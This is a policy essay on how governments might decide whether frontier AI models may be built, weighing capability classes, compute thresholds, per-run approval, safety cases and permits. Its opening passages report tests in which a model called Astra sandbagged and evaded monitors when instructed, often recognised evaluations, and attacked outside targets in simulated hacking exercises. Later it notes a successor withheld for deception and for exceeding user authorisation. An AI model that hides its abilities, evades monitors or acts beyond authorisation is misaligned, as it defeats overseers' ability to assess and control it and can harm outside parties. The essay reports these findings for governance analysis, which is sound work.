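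A test can also understate a model's ability because the testers have not found the best way to use it, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be harder to correct. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and evade monitoring, the model could apparently do so undetected by monitors designed to catch it. These tests do not show that Astra hides abilities unprompted.

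A model can hide its abilities selectively only if it recognises when it is being tested, and Astra often does. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. The rate was 41.1% at the next setting down, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

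It is less certain whether the awareness changes behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. When they explicitly ruled out using it, Astra did so in 2 of 500. The model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute did not know how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacked only targets that it correctly believed to be fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks.

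OpenAI found little sign that test awareness distorted the results of one comparison. It replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found 53% fewer serious violations by Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when it excluded cases in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. However, OpenAI could not exclude cases in which a model recognized a test without mentioning it.

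These findings partly support Cohen and colleagues' argument. Testing is still useful because it exposes bad behaviour in current models, including the simulated attacks on outside targets. But a good result is harder to interpret when the model detects that it is being tested, and Cohen and colleagues were writing about agents more capable than these. Measurements of ability are also easier to defend than measurements of good conduct. A model that breaks into a browser has the ability to do so, whether or not it detected the test, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability.

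### Whether a forecast with a safety margin is enough

Supporters of capability classes can reply that a decision before training only needs a forecast good enough to identify runs that might cross the threshold. A regulator could require the developer to show that the planned model will probably stay below the threshold by a stated margin. A developer that could not show this would have to treat the model as a member of the class from the start.

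OpenAI already does something similar with finished models. Its 2026 framework describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule out that it is, even without direct evidence. For models that may be sandbagging, the 2025 framework allows OpenAI to use a cautious upper estimate of their true performance. Doing this before training would be a larger step, because the developer would have only forecasts and earlier models as evidence.

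A wide margin is easier to accept in a scheme like OpenAI's, which requires extra safeguards for models in the class, than in a ban. Extra safeguards take money and time when there is a false alarm, as with the monitoring and delays that OpenAI accepted for Astra. A false alarm under a ban keeps a harmless and perhaps useful model from being built.

Abrupt progress makes the margin harder to set. A margin wide enough to cover a rise like the one on ARC-AGI-3 would put almost every new frontier model in the class, making the rule hardly narrower than a decision about the whole frontier. Testing more often would help, since each forecast would only have to cover the period until the next test. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for testing at a chosen point during development when the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes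 safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. This approach assumes that the developer can contain the partly trained model while testing it.

The problem is also worst the first time a model crosses a threshold. After Astra, OpenAI can presume that its next flagship model will be Critical in cybersecurity, though models in that class may come to differ greatly in other ways. Developers can't presume this about a threshold that no model has crossed, and the first superintelligence or highly capable planning agent may do irreversible harm. Someone who takes that danger seriously would want developers to stop well below the threshold, even if that means giving up some models that would have been safe.

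## Deciding by the computing power used in training

A developer knows roughly how much computing power it plans to use to train its next model, but it cannot be sure what the model will be able to do. If forecasts of ability are too unreliable for deciding whether a model may be built, a government can instead set a threshold for computing power and make one decision for every training run above it, regardless of the resulting models' abilities.

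Many supporters of deciding by computing power regard it as second best. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They would have preferred limits based on a model's abilities, but wrote that nobody can confidently predict before training what a new model will do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the same reason and adds that waiting to judge the finished model is untenable when somebody could steal it.

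Compute also has practical advantages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A large training run needs specialised buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can notice it. Governments can restrict who gets the chips, and anyone with the right records can count the operations. All of this is much harder to do with training data or algorithms.

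Training compute tends to go with greater ability in a model, but it does no direct harm. A compute threshold is therefore only loosely comparable to a limit on radiation dose, because radiation causes harm directly.

### How to count a run

For an ordinary language model there is a simple rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

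Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the same figure, which Meta's researchers reported. It is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26.

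A developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can do this calculation in advance. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the truth. An error of that size would put the estimate for Llama anywhere from about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds. Precision matters mainly when a developer plans a training run close to a threshold, perhaps on purpose.

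The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a small model for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An inspector could do this calculation without seeing the model or its data.

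Governments could check training compute from outside. Cloud companies already keep much of the necessary information for billing. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. But the European and American rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves, and governments have not yet set up an independent technical way to check them.

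Counting the computing power used in training requires rules about what to include. The Commission includes the computing used to generate private training data, even for samples the developer discards, but excludes safety testing and failed experiments. It counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. The MIRI draft converts operations to a standard precision and uses whichever total is higher. Two regulators could therefore get different totals for the same training run, although the differences will rarely matter when thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

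### What the law requires above a threshold

Current law imposes duties on developers who carry out large training runs but does not require them to get permission. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The law then classes it as a model with systemic risk. The developer's main duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, are to notify the Commission and to take steps to keep the model safe and secure. These steps include testing the model, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft.

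The duties can begin before the model exists. The Commission expects developers to estimate compute before the main training run, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It counts the model's life from the start of that run, and the developer must keep assessing and reducing risks throughout. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who breach these duties. But developers do not have to apply for permission or wait for a reply before training.

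A developer may argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the class. It must show that the model lacks the relevant capabilities or otherwise presents no systemic risk, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models in the class.

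In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. It requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but not to get the state's permission before training.

All these rules assume that the developer will decide whether to build the model. Lawmakers have used compute to identify who must take extra care, but not to decide which models are justified. In radiation protection, requiring extra care would be a matter for optimisation.

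### Thresholds that forbid training or require permission

The MIRI draft goes much further. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules for training:

| Computing used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; inspectors must approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from specific exemptions |
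| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

In the middle band, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run. They would have access to the code and data and check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could stop a run if the partly trained model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology. The draft combines a general refusal for the largest runs with individual decisions about smaller ones.

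The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low by current standards. Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times as much computing power to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much computing power produces a dangerous model, and because better methods will let the same amount produce a more capable one. They defend setting a numerical limit by pointing to arms control. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, which left less room for argument than a ban on "large" tests would have.

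Belfield would use a compute threshold to decide which training runs need scrutiny, and would make the scrutiny stricter over time. At first, developers would notify the government before a large run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval, as companies already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He took 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard in 2024 and said governments intended to raise it as models grew. A regulator would still have to decide whether a run above the threshold was acceptable.

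*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several treaty proposals, whose ceilings and licensing thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest would forbid training many models that were already in use in 2025, while the highest would allow a run using about 26 times as much computing power as Llama's. A regulator can determine fairly precisely whether a run crosses a threshold, but the evidence for any particular threshold is weak.

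### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the amount needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would need the following amount three years later:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

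By then, a developer could reproduce the model without crossing either the European or the Californian threshold. The computing power required for training would fall below 10^25 operations after just over two years, and below MIRI's ceiling after just over four.

The result depends heavily on the rate. If the requirement halved each year, the same capability would still need about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP after three years, which is above the European threshold. If the requirement fell fivefold each year, the capability would need only 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The threefold figure is an average, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven, which Scher and colleagues equate to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A regulator might have little warning of another such jump.

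Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify models with a particular dangerous ability, it has to fall as developers become able to produce that ability with less computing power. A threshold for identifying the most advanced models has to rise, because developers keep training larger ones. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and that some researchers have recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26.

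EU law seems to be aimed at the most advanced models. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says that this level is not fixed. A boundary that rises with the best models can leave out an ability that is still dangerous. That may be tolerable in a law that only imposes duties. But in a system for deciding what may be built, a capability that needed permission one year would need none a few years later, when more people could afford it.

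MIRI's ceiling is meant to prevent dangerous AI, so it would have to fall as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues would try to stop those efficiency gains by restricting research into better training methods as well as the training runs themselves. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that consumer computers would otherwise eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous AI. A lasting ceiling may therefore require limits on both large training runs and what researchers study.

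Without such a ban, somebody has to keep revising the threshold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve, and for supplementing it with tests of capability. The Commission can make these changes by a delegated act, without new legislation. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

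Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests to decide when to revise the threshold. Regulators would adjust it if a model reached a given level of performance with less computing power than its predecessors needed. This is less demanding than testing to predict the dangerous abilities of each planned model, but regulators would learn of the need for a change only after somebody had trained the more efficient model. Because capability tests are imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin.

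A lower threshold is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a site of that size would need almost four months for a run of 10^26 FLOP and little more than a day for one of 10^24. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites might miss, would need over three years for the larger run but only twelve days for the smaller. Satellites would therefore be much more useful for enforcing the higher threshold.

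Governments can also look for hidden computing capacity through sales records, informants and inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless conclude that finding it is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing requirement falls. They expect controls on new chips to last longer because so few companies can make them. Monitoring known sites should also remain possible, at greater cost. Their analysis covers technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles.

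### Capability that the count misses

Even if the threshold is up to date, training compute is an incomplete measure. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways to get a highly capable model while staying below a threshold, all of which Pistillo and Villalobos identified earlier. A developer can train a smaller existing model further, reuse components of other models, expand an already trained model, or use much more computing power when the model answers a question, for example by having it reason at greater length or make many attempts.

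Regulators can partly close the first three gaps by adding up all the training behind a model. The Commission counts the computing power used to train any existing parameters that a developer merges or builds into a new model, and it has separate rules for companies that modify someone else's model. The MIRI draft sets a lower limit on further training than on initial training because many large models are already available for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues say it is not feasible to prevent people from using these models, but it is feasible to prevent large modifications to them.

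Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is harder to account for. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer need not count the compute used to train the large model. If training the large model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and producing the outputs and training the small model took 10^24, the small model's total would be 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold, although much of its capability came from the larger run. This happens because compute is counted separately for each model. Adding all of the large model's compute to the total of every model trained on its outputs would create the opposite problem, because even a very limited model would then have a huge total.

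Computing power spent when a model is used is the most difficult gap, because it requires no additional training. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could reason for longer or try repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but if they are even roughly right, the trade-off could equal as much as four years of efficiency gains at the historical rate.

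*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes that any measure of a model's performance include the computing power used when the model runs. It also notes that the extra training that prepares a model to benefit from longer reasoning can take very little computing power, so a lower limit on further training might not prevent it. A combined measure would describe a finished model better but would be less useful for deciding whether to allow a training run, because the computing power used when the model runs depends on later choices by the developer and its customers. A regulator could ask for a planned maximum, but would then need a way to enforce it for as long as the model existed.

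### Whether compute works as a first filter

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called compute thresholds shortsighted. As Ansari recounts her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute does not always bring more risk. She also objected that thresholds ignore how developers can improve a model's performance after training. The growth of long reasoning since then has strengthened this second objection.

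Large training runs can also produce fairly harmless models, so someone has to look at the purpose of a run as well as its size. The Commission gives the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP. That is ten times the Commission's general guide for recognising a general-purpose model, which is 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission would not treat the model as general-purpose because it can do so little else.

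Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that compute only has to identify the models worth examining. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. Ansari is more critical but still considers training compute a useful pre-screen. The European rules use compute in this way. Developers can challenge the presumption that the threshold creates, and the Commission can add models that the threshold misses.

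This defence is persuasive for rules like the European ones, because mistakes there are fairly easy to correct. A developer wrongly brought under the rules has some extra work until the Commission accepts its arguments. If the Commission overlooks a dangerous model, it can impose the duties later, although the model may already have done harm.

A compute threshold is weaker when the decision is whether a model may be built. A developer below the threshold would not need permission, so a regulator would notice an unexpectedly capable model only after the developer had built it. Lowering the threshold would reduce that danger but would also bring in more harmless training runs, as a wide safety margin in a capability rule would. A regulator could sensibly exempt those runs only by examining them individually.

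Controls on how models are used could make it safer to set a training threshold too high, because a provider could still limit what customers did with an underestimated model. Of the twenty methods Ansari examined, fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use commercially, such as tools for monitoring requests. But Ansari found none of them adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself, and they are much less effective once people can run a model on their own hardware. Someone worried about those cases would still want the decision made before training.

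## Deciding training run by training run

The narrowest option is to examine each large training run separately. A developer would describe its plans for a new model to a regulator, which would permit or refuse that run without ruling on other developers' models. This most closely resembles the third level of justification in medicine, the decision about one patient.

### What a regulator can examine before a run

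A planned training run is more concrete than a future model's abilities, because it has an owner, a plan, a place and a starting date. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came from what was then OpenAI's largest training run, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips at Stargate, the company's data-centre project. Belfield notes that a frontier run takes months, uses a large part of a company's computing power and follows a lot of planning and internal checks. He thinks sharing the resulting risk assessment with a government would add little to the developer's work.

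The regulator could look at the training data and how the developer plans to grade the model's attempts, since careless grading can reward cheating. It could also check whether the model will have internet access, who can copy its parameters, and who would stop the run if something went wrong.

These details matter because a model can do harm in one training environment that it could not do in another. Since the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI has restructured its research systems and now considers training frontier models responsible only if they have no live internet access. An inspector could check whether a particular run had live internet access, which a classification of the model's abilities would not show.

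Theft is another reason for a regulator to check a developer's security before training, since a check afterwards would come too late. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models in the United States, points out that a finished model amounts to a single computer file. A foreign state could copy the file before the developer released anything, and would then have the model without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train it. RAND, a research institute, has defined five levels of security for model parameters. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

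A developer also loses less if it is refused at this stage. It has paid for preparations but not for the run, and it does not yet have a valuable model that its staff and investors want to use. The refusal can be specific too. If the inspectors find that the training cluster is badly isolated, the developer can fix the fault and apply again. Under a ban on a whole class of models, even a developer with good precautions has no way to get approval.

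The regulator still cannot examine the model itself, so the model's abilities remain hard to forecast. But the regulator can rely less on the forecast by requiring precautions that would be sufficient even if the model turned out more capable than expected.

### Two schemes for approving a run

*Certified Safe* follows the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. It imagines a similar agency for AI, perhaps within the Department of Energy. Any model whose planned training exceeded a large compute threshold would go through four steps:

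1. Before training, the developer applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's abilities will progress. The agency verifies the safety and security measures that the two have agreed.
2. During training, which the agency monitors, the agency lists the requirements for legal deployment and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
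3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the agency checks the results against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a "deployment card" that states how the developer may use or release it, with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

Only the authorisation in the first step decides whether the model may be built. Aviation regulators concentrate on testing a prototype before they let the manufacturer produce and sell the design. *Certified Safe* adds an approval before training mainly because a thief can copy a model but not an aeroplane. It accepts that a new agency might begin with approval before release, and add approval before training once models became more attractive to thieves. The July break-in gives another reason for approval before training, because the harm came from the developer's own tests rather than from theft.

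*Certified Safe* acknowledges that a developer could falsify its results, use the model internally without permission, or release a different model from the one the agency approved. It also acknowledges that it is hard to write a complete list of requirements for a general-purpose model and to design an experiment that reliably demonstrates each one. These last two problems mostly affect the later steps, because an agency can check a training cluster's security without knowing everything the finished model might do.

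*Certified Safe* suggests estimating the model's abilities at checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The agency could compare these estimates with the developer's predictions. If the model was improving much faster than predicted, the agency and the developer would find out while they could still stop the run.

Belfield's gradual route from notification to approval would lead to a similar result. In its second stage, developers would have to submit a structured argument that the training run was acceptably safe, with evidence about the expected abilities and risks, details of information security, and testing plans. Independent assessors could comment on this argument or carry out the assessment themselves. In the last stage, a run could go ahead only if regulators were assured that its risks were low enough. Release would require a separate decision, at which point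 regulators could call for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data.

Someone also has to detect runs that developers do not report. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Governments could also reserve the newest chips for companies that accept oversight.

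The gradual route would give officials some practice in reading risk assessments before they had to refuse anyone. But developers may move faster than the institutions. Belfield expected his proposals to take years or decades to build. Two years after he wrote, OpenAI had a model at its Critical level of cyber capability, and the American government had dropped even the requirement to report large training runs.

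### Safety cases for training

The structured argument in Belfield's second stage is usually called a safety case. It explains, with evidence, why a specific activity is acceptably safe in a specific setting. Nuclear power plant operators already have to produce safety cases. For AI, most people first thought of them as a condition for release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still define them as arguments that a system is safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes the wider view that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counts fine-tuning (smaller-scale further training) as development.

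On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and published guidelines for working towards them. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The training team explains how it will keep the model from learning to misbehave, contain the model, and monitor the run. Someone from another team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

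The approval can be reconsidered after training begins. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company is supposed to start pausing all related training. This resembles the British rule that new evidence can reopen a decision about a radiation practice, except that under OpenAI's guidelines the activity stops while people reconsider.

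OpenAI was already making decisions of this type in the summer. Immediately after the July break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working on any run in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided item by item which of the affected work could resume. While its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, staff used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards. After restarting the large run on 28 August, OpenAI still held back some smaller experimental ones. The company could evidently delay some runs without stopping them all.

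Outsiders can examine training as well, given enough access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving four independent assessors access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months. They will first assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. Tests of a finished model would check this claim only indirectly, because it concerns how OpenAI trained its models.

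Critics doubt that the September guidelines are enough. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that fully carrying them out would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also distrusts relying on lists of risks, presumably because the worst danger may be one that nobody listed. Sean Heelan, whom he quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes its reinforcement learning must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks OpenAI should train only if it can guarantee that its models will not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure.

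Heelan's complaint is about the difference between optimisation and justification. In a safety case, the developer argues that a run is safe enough, whereas a doctor who justifies a scan also has to say what good it will do the patient. Neither *Certified Safe* nor Belfield would require the developer to show that the new model is worth having, even though *Certified Safe* notes that American drug regulators require evidence that a drug works as well as that it is safe. Heelan's own test does not weigh benefits against harms either.

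A regulator could ask for such evidence. The developer of a model meant only to predict protein shapes could describe the expected benefit quite precisely, but the developer of a general-purpose model could say much less, because the benefit depends on what millions of users later do with the model. Applications for general-purpose models would probably resemble one another. For frontier models, individual decisions are therefore better suited to judging a training run's dangers and precautions than its benefits.

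### Where one run ends and another begins

All these schemes depend on people being able to tell what counts as one run. Even if a run is defined as one continuous use of computing power, a single product may result from many runs, and the boundaries between them are partly a matter of convenience.

Suppose a developer first carries out pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. It follows this with a reinforcement learning run that teaches the model to solve problems and write code, and releases the result. A second reinforcement learning run starts from the released version and produces its successor. Meanwhile another team takes a checkpoint from halfway through the first reinforcement learning run and trains it to find flaws in software. Finally, the developer distils the successor into a small, cheap model. The computing power might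 look like this, with invented figures:

| Stage | Used in this run (FLOP) | Total behind the model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| First reinforcement learning run | 3 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Second reinforcement learning run | 4 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Branch trained to find software flaws | 5 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Distilled small model | 10^24 | 10^24, if the larger model's training does not count |

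A rule requiring permission for any single run above 10^26 FLOP would produce one decision here, about pre-training. The team working on software flaws would not need permission, although its branch may be the most dangerous of the five models. A rule based on a model's total training compute would cover that branch and both reinforcement learning runs. It would also cover an afternoon of extra training to make the released model more polite, because that model's total already exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

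OpenAI's guidelines divide the history in nearly the opposite way, since they concern reinforcement learning. This emphasis makes sense because a model may run code and use tools during reinforcement learning, so it can do damage before training is over, whereas during pre-training it only predicts text. But everything that follows builds on the pre-trained model, and once it exists the developer can keep returning to it.

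OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes, the company still hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. That is sensible if the faults came from the last stage of training, but if they came from the base model, each new run could reproduce them, and a decision about one run would not remove the cause.

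Anthropic delayed the earlier stage, pre-training, of new frontier models by six weeks, for reasons it said were independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). "Pausing training" can therefore mean different things at different companies.

The word "continuous" in the definition also causes problems. Hardware faults can interrupt a long run, and developers sometimes stop one to change the data. If every interruption begins a new run, a developer could divide the pre-training in the example into three parts, each below 10^26 FLOP, and never need permission. If an interruption does not begin a new run, a developer that trains a model a little more each week could claim it is still carrying out the run the regulator approved two years earlier.

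One run can also affect another without passing on any parameters, because a model may write a different model's training data or grade its answers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to be able to trace all such uses of a model that turns out to be misaligned (not behaving as its developers intended), so that they can undo the effects. In the example, the branch trained on software flaws might grade the successor's secure programming. A regulator who examined only the successor's run would then need to know about the branch, even though the successor is not descended from it.

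One way around these difficulties is to approve a plan instead of each run. *Certified Safe* comes close to this, because its training authorisation covers a planned model and its timetable. The authorisation could name the base model, the planned reinforcement learning runs and a total amount of computing power. The developer would need an amendment for anything outside the plan, such as the branch for finding software flaws. This would work well for pre-training, which developers have to plan long in advance. It would suit reinforcement learning less well if developers choose each run after seeing the results of the last.

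Another possibility is to require a decision only when a run will probably make the model much more capable. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Altman said in September that OpenAI prepares safety cases before certain reinforcement learning runs that it expects to increase a model's capabilities significantly. That covers fewer runs than the later proposal, which would include every frontier reinforcement learning run. The developer would not have to apply before the politeness training, but probably would before the second reinforcement learning run. However, this approach relies on the developer's forecast of what the run will achieve, which is the weak point of deciding by capability.

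A third approach is to make the decision when a model is about to reach a certain level of capability, whichever run gets it there. InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It would therefore be more useful for tracking pre-training than reinforcement learning, which developers often use to improve reasoning. Partly for this reason, the proposal includes other tests, but those bring back the problems of measuring capability.

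A regulator that decides run by run thus needs another measure to determine which runs require a decision. OpenAI used one in August, when it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the invented history, pre-training probably deserves a decision because nobody has the model before that run. Both reinforcement learning runs deserve one because the model becomes more capable and can act while it is learning. The branch for finding software flaws is small, but it needs a decision because it is meant to strengthen a dangerous ability. The case for a separate decision about the distilled model is weaker if it can do nothing that the larger model cannot. Releasing it raises a separate question, because more people could run a small model on their own computers.

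### Acting on one identified model

Governments can also act against a particular model without approving training runs in advance. In June 2026 an American export-control order suspended two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had already built both, so the order came too late to prevent their development.

Several proposed American laws also cover individual models. They include the FRONTIER Act in the House (H.R. 9925), a Senate draft, and an October 2026 draft bill from Anthropic that sets harm thresholds and gives a court a role. The powers in these proposals would let the government decide what may be built only if it could use them before training. Harm thresholds would be hard to apply then, because officials would have only a forecast of the harm.

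Much would also depend on how a law defined the model. In the invented history, a government might suspend the released version after finding that it was dangerous. If the suspension covered later versions, it would prevent the second reinforcement learning run and so act as a decision about building. If it covered only the released parameters, the developer could continue training and give the result a new name.

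In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt OpenAI's development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. The order would cover every training run that contributed to ChatGPT, so the court would not have to define where each run began and ended. But it would also stop harmless improvements, and other companies could keep developing similar models. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

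## Combining a general approval with individual checks

A regulator examining one training run can find that the computing cluster is badly isolated, but is poorly placed to decide whether anyone should build models of that kind. It can consider that question when it decides about a whole class of models, but it cannot then inspect precautions that no developer has planned yet. A system can combine a general decision on whether developers may build a certain kind of model with individual decisions on whether particular cases fit that approval.

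Individual decisions are also hard to interpret without a general decision behind them. The advocacy group ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, a developer with a blocked model cannot tell whether officials object to its precautions, which it could improve, or to every model with the same abilities. Developers would face the same uncertainty if officials refused training runs without stating a rule.

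### General and individual permits

In American administrative law, a permit allows somebody to do what the law would otherwise forbid. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, an abridgement of their 2014 article, Biber and Ruhl (2016) distinguish general permits from specific, or individual, permits.

An agency issues a general permit for a category of activity before anyone applies. Anyone whose activity fits the category may go ahead, though some schemes require them to notify the agency first. The activity stays lawful unless the agency withdraws its approval. Someone who needs an individual permit must submit the facts of their case and wait, because the activity is unlawful until the agency approves it. The agency does most of its work on a general permit when writing it, and on individual permits after applications arrive.

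Biber and Ruhl recommend choosing between the two according to how much harm an activity could do and how much one case differs from another:

| | Cases differ little | Cases differ a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of harm | General permit | Something in between |
| High risk of harm | Something in between | Individual permit |

Under this rule, pre-training a new frontier model would need an individual permit. An afternoon of training to make a released model more polite could probably go ahead under a general permit, which would let the developer notify the regulator and start work unless the regulator objected.

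The regulator would still need a way to pick out unusual cases. Under one American water pollution scheme, any interested person can ask the agency to require an individual permit for a project that a general permit would otherwise cover. Biber and Ruhl doubt that this protects much, because people rarely know about a project unless they regularly read the notices. Outsiders would know even less about work inside an AI company, so the regulator would have to find the unusual training runs itself.

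Biber and Ruhl would use general permits more often where individual permits would burden small businesses or where the agency does not need new information. Neither reason applies strongly to frontier training, because only a few large companies can afford it and regulators still know little about it.

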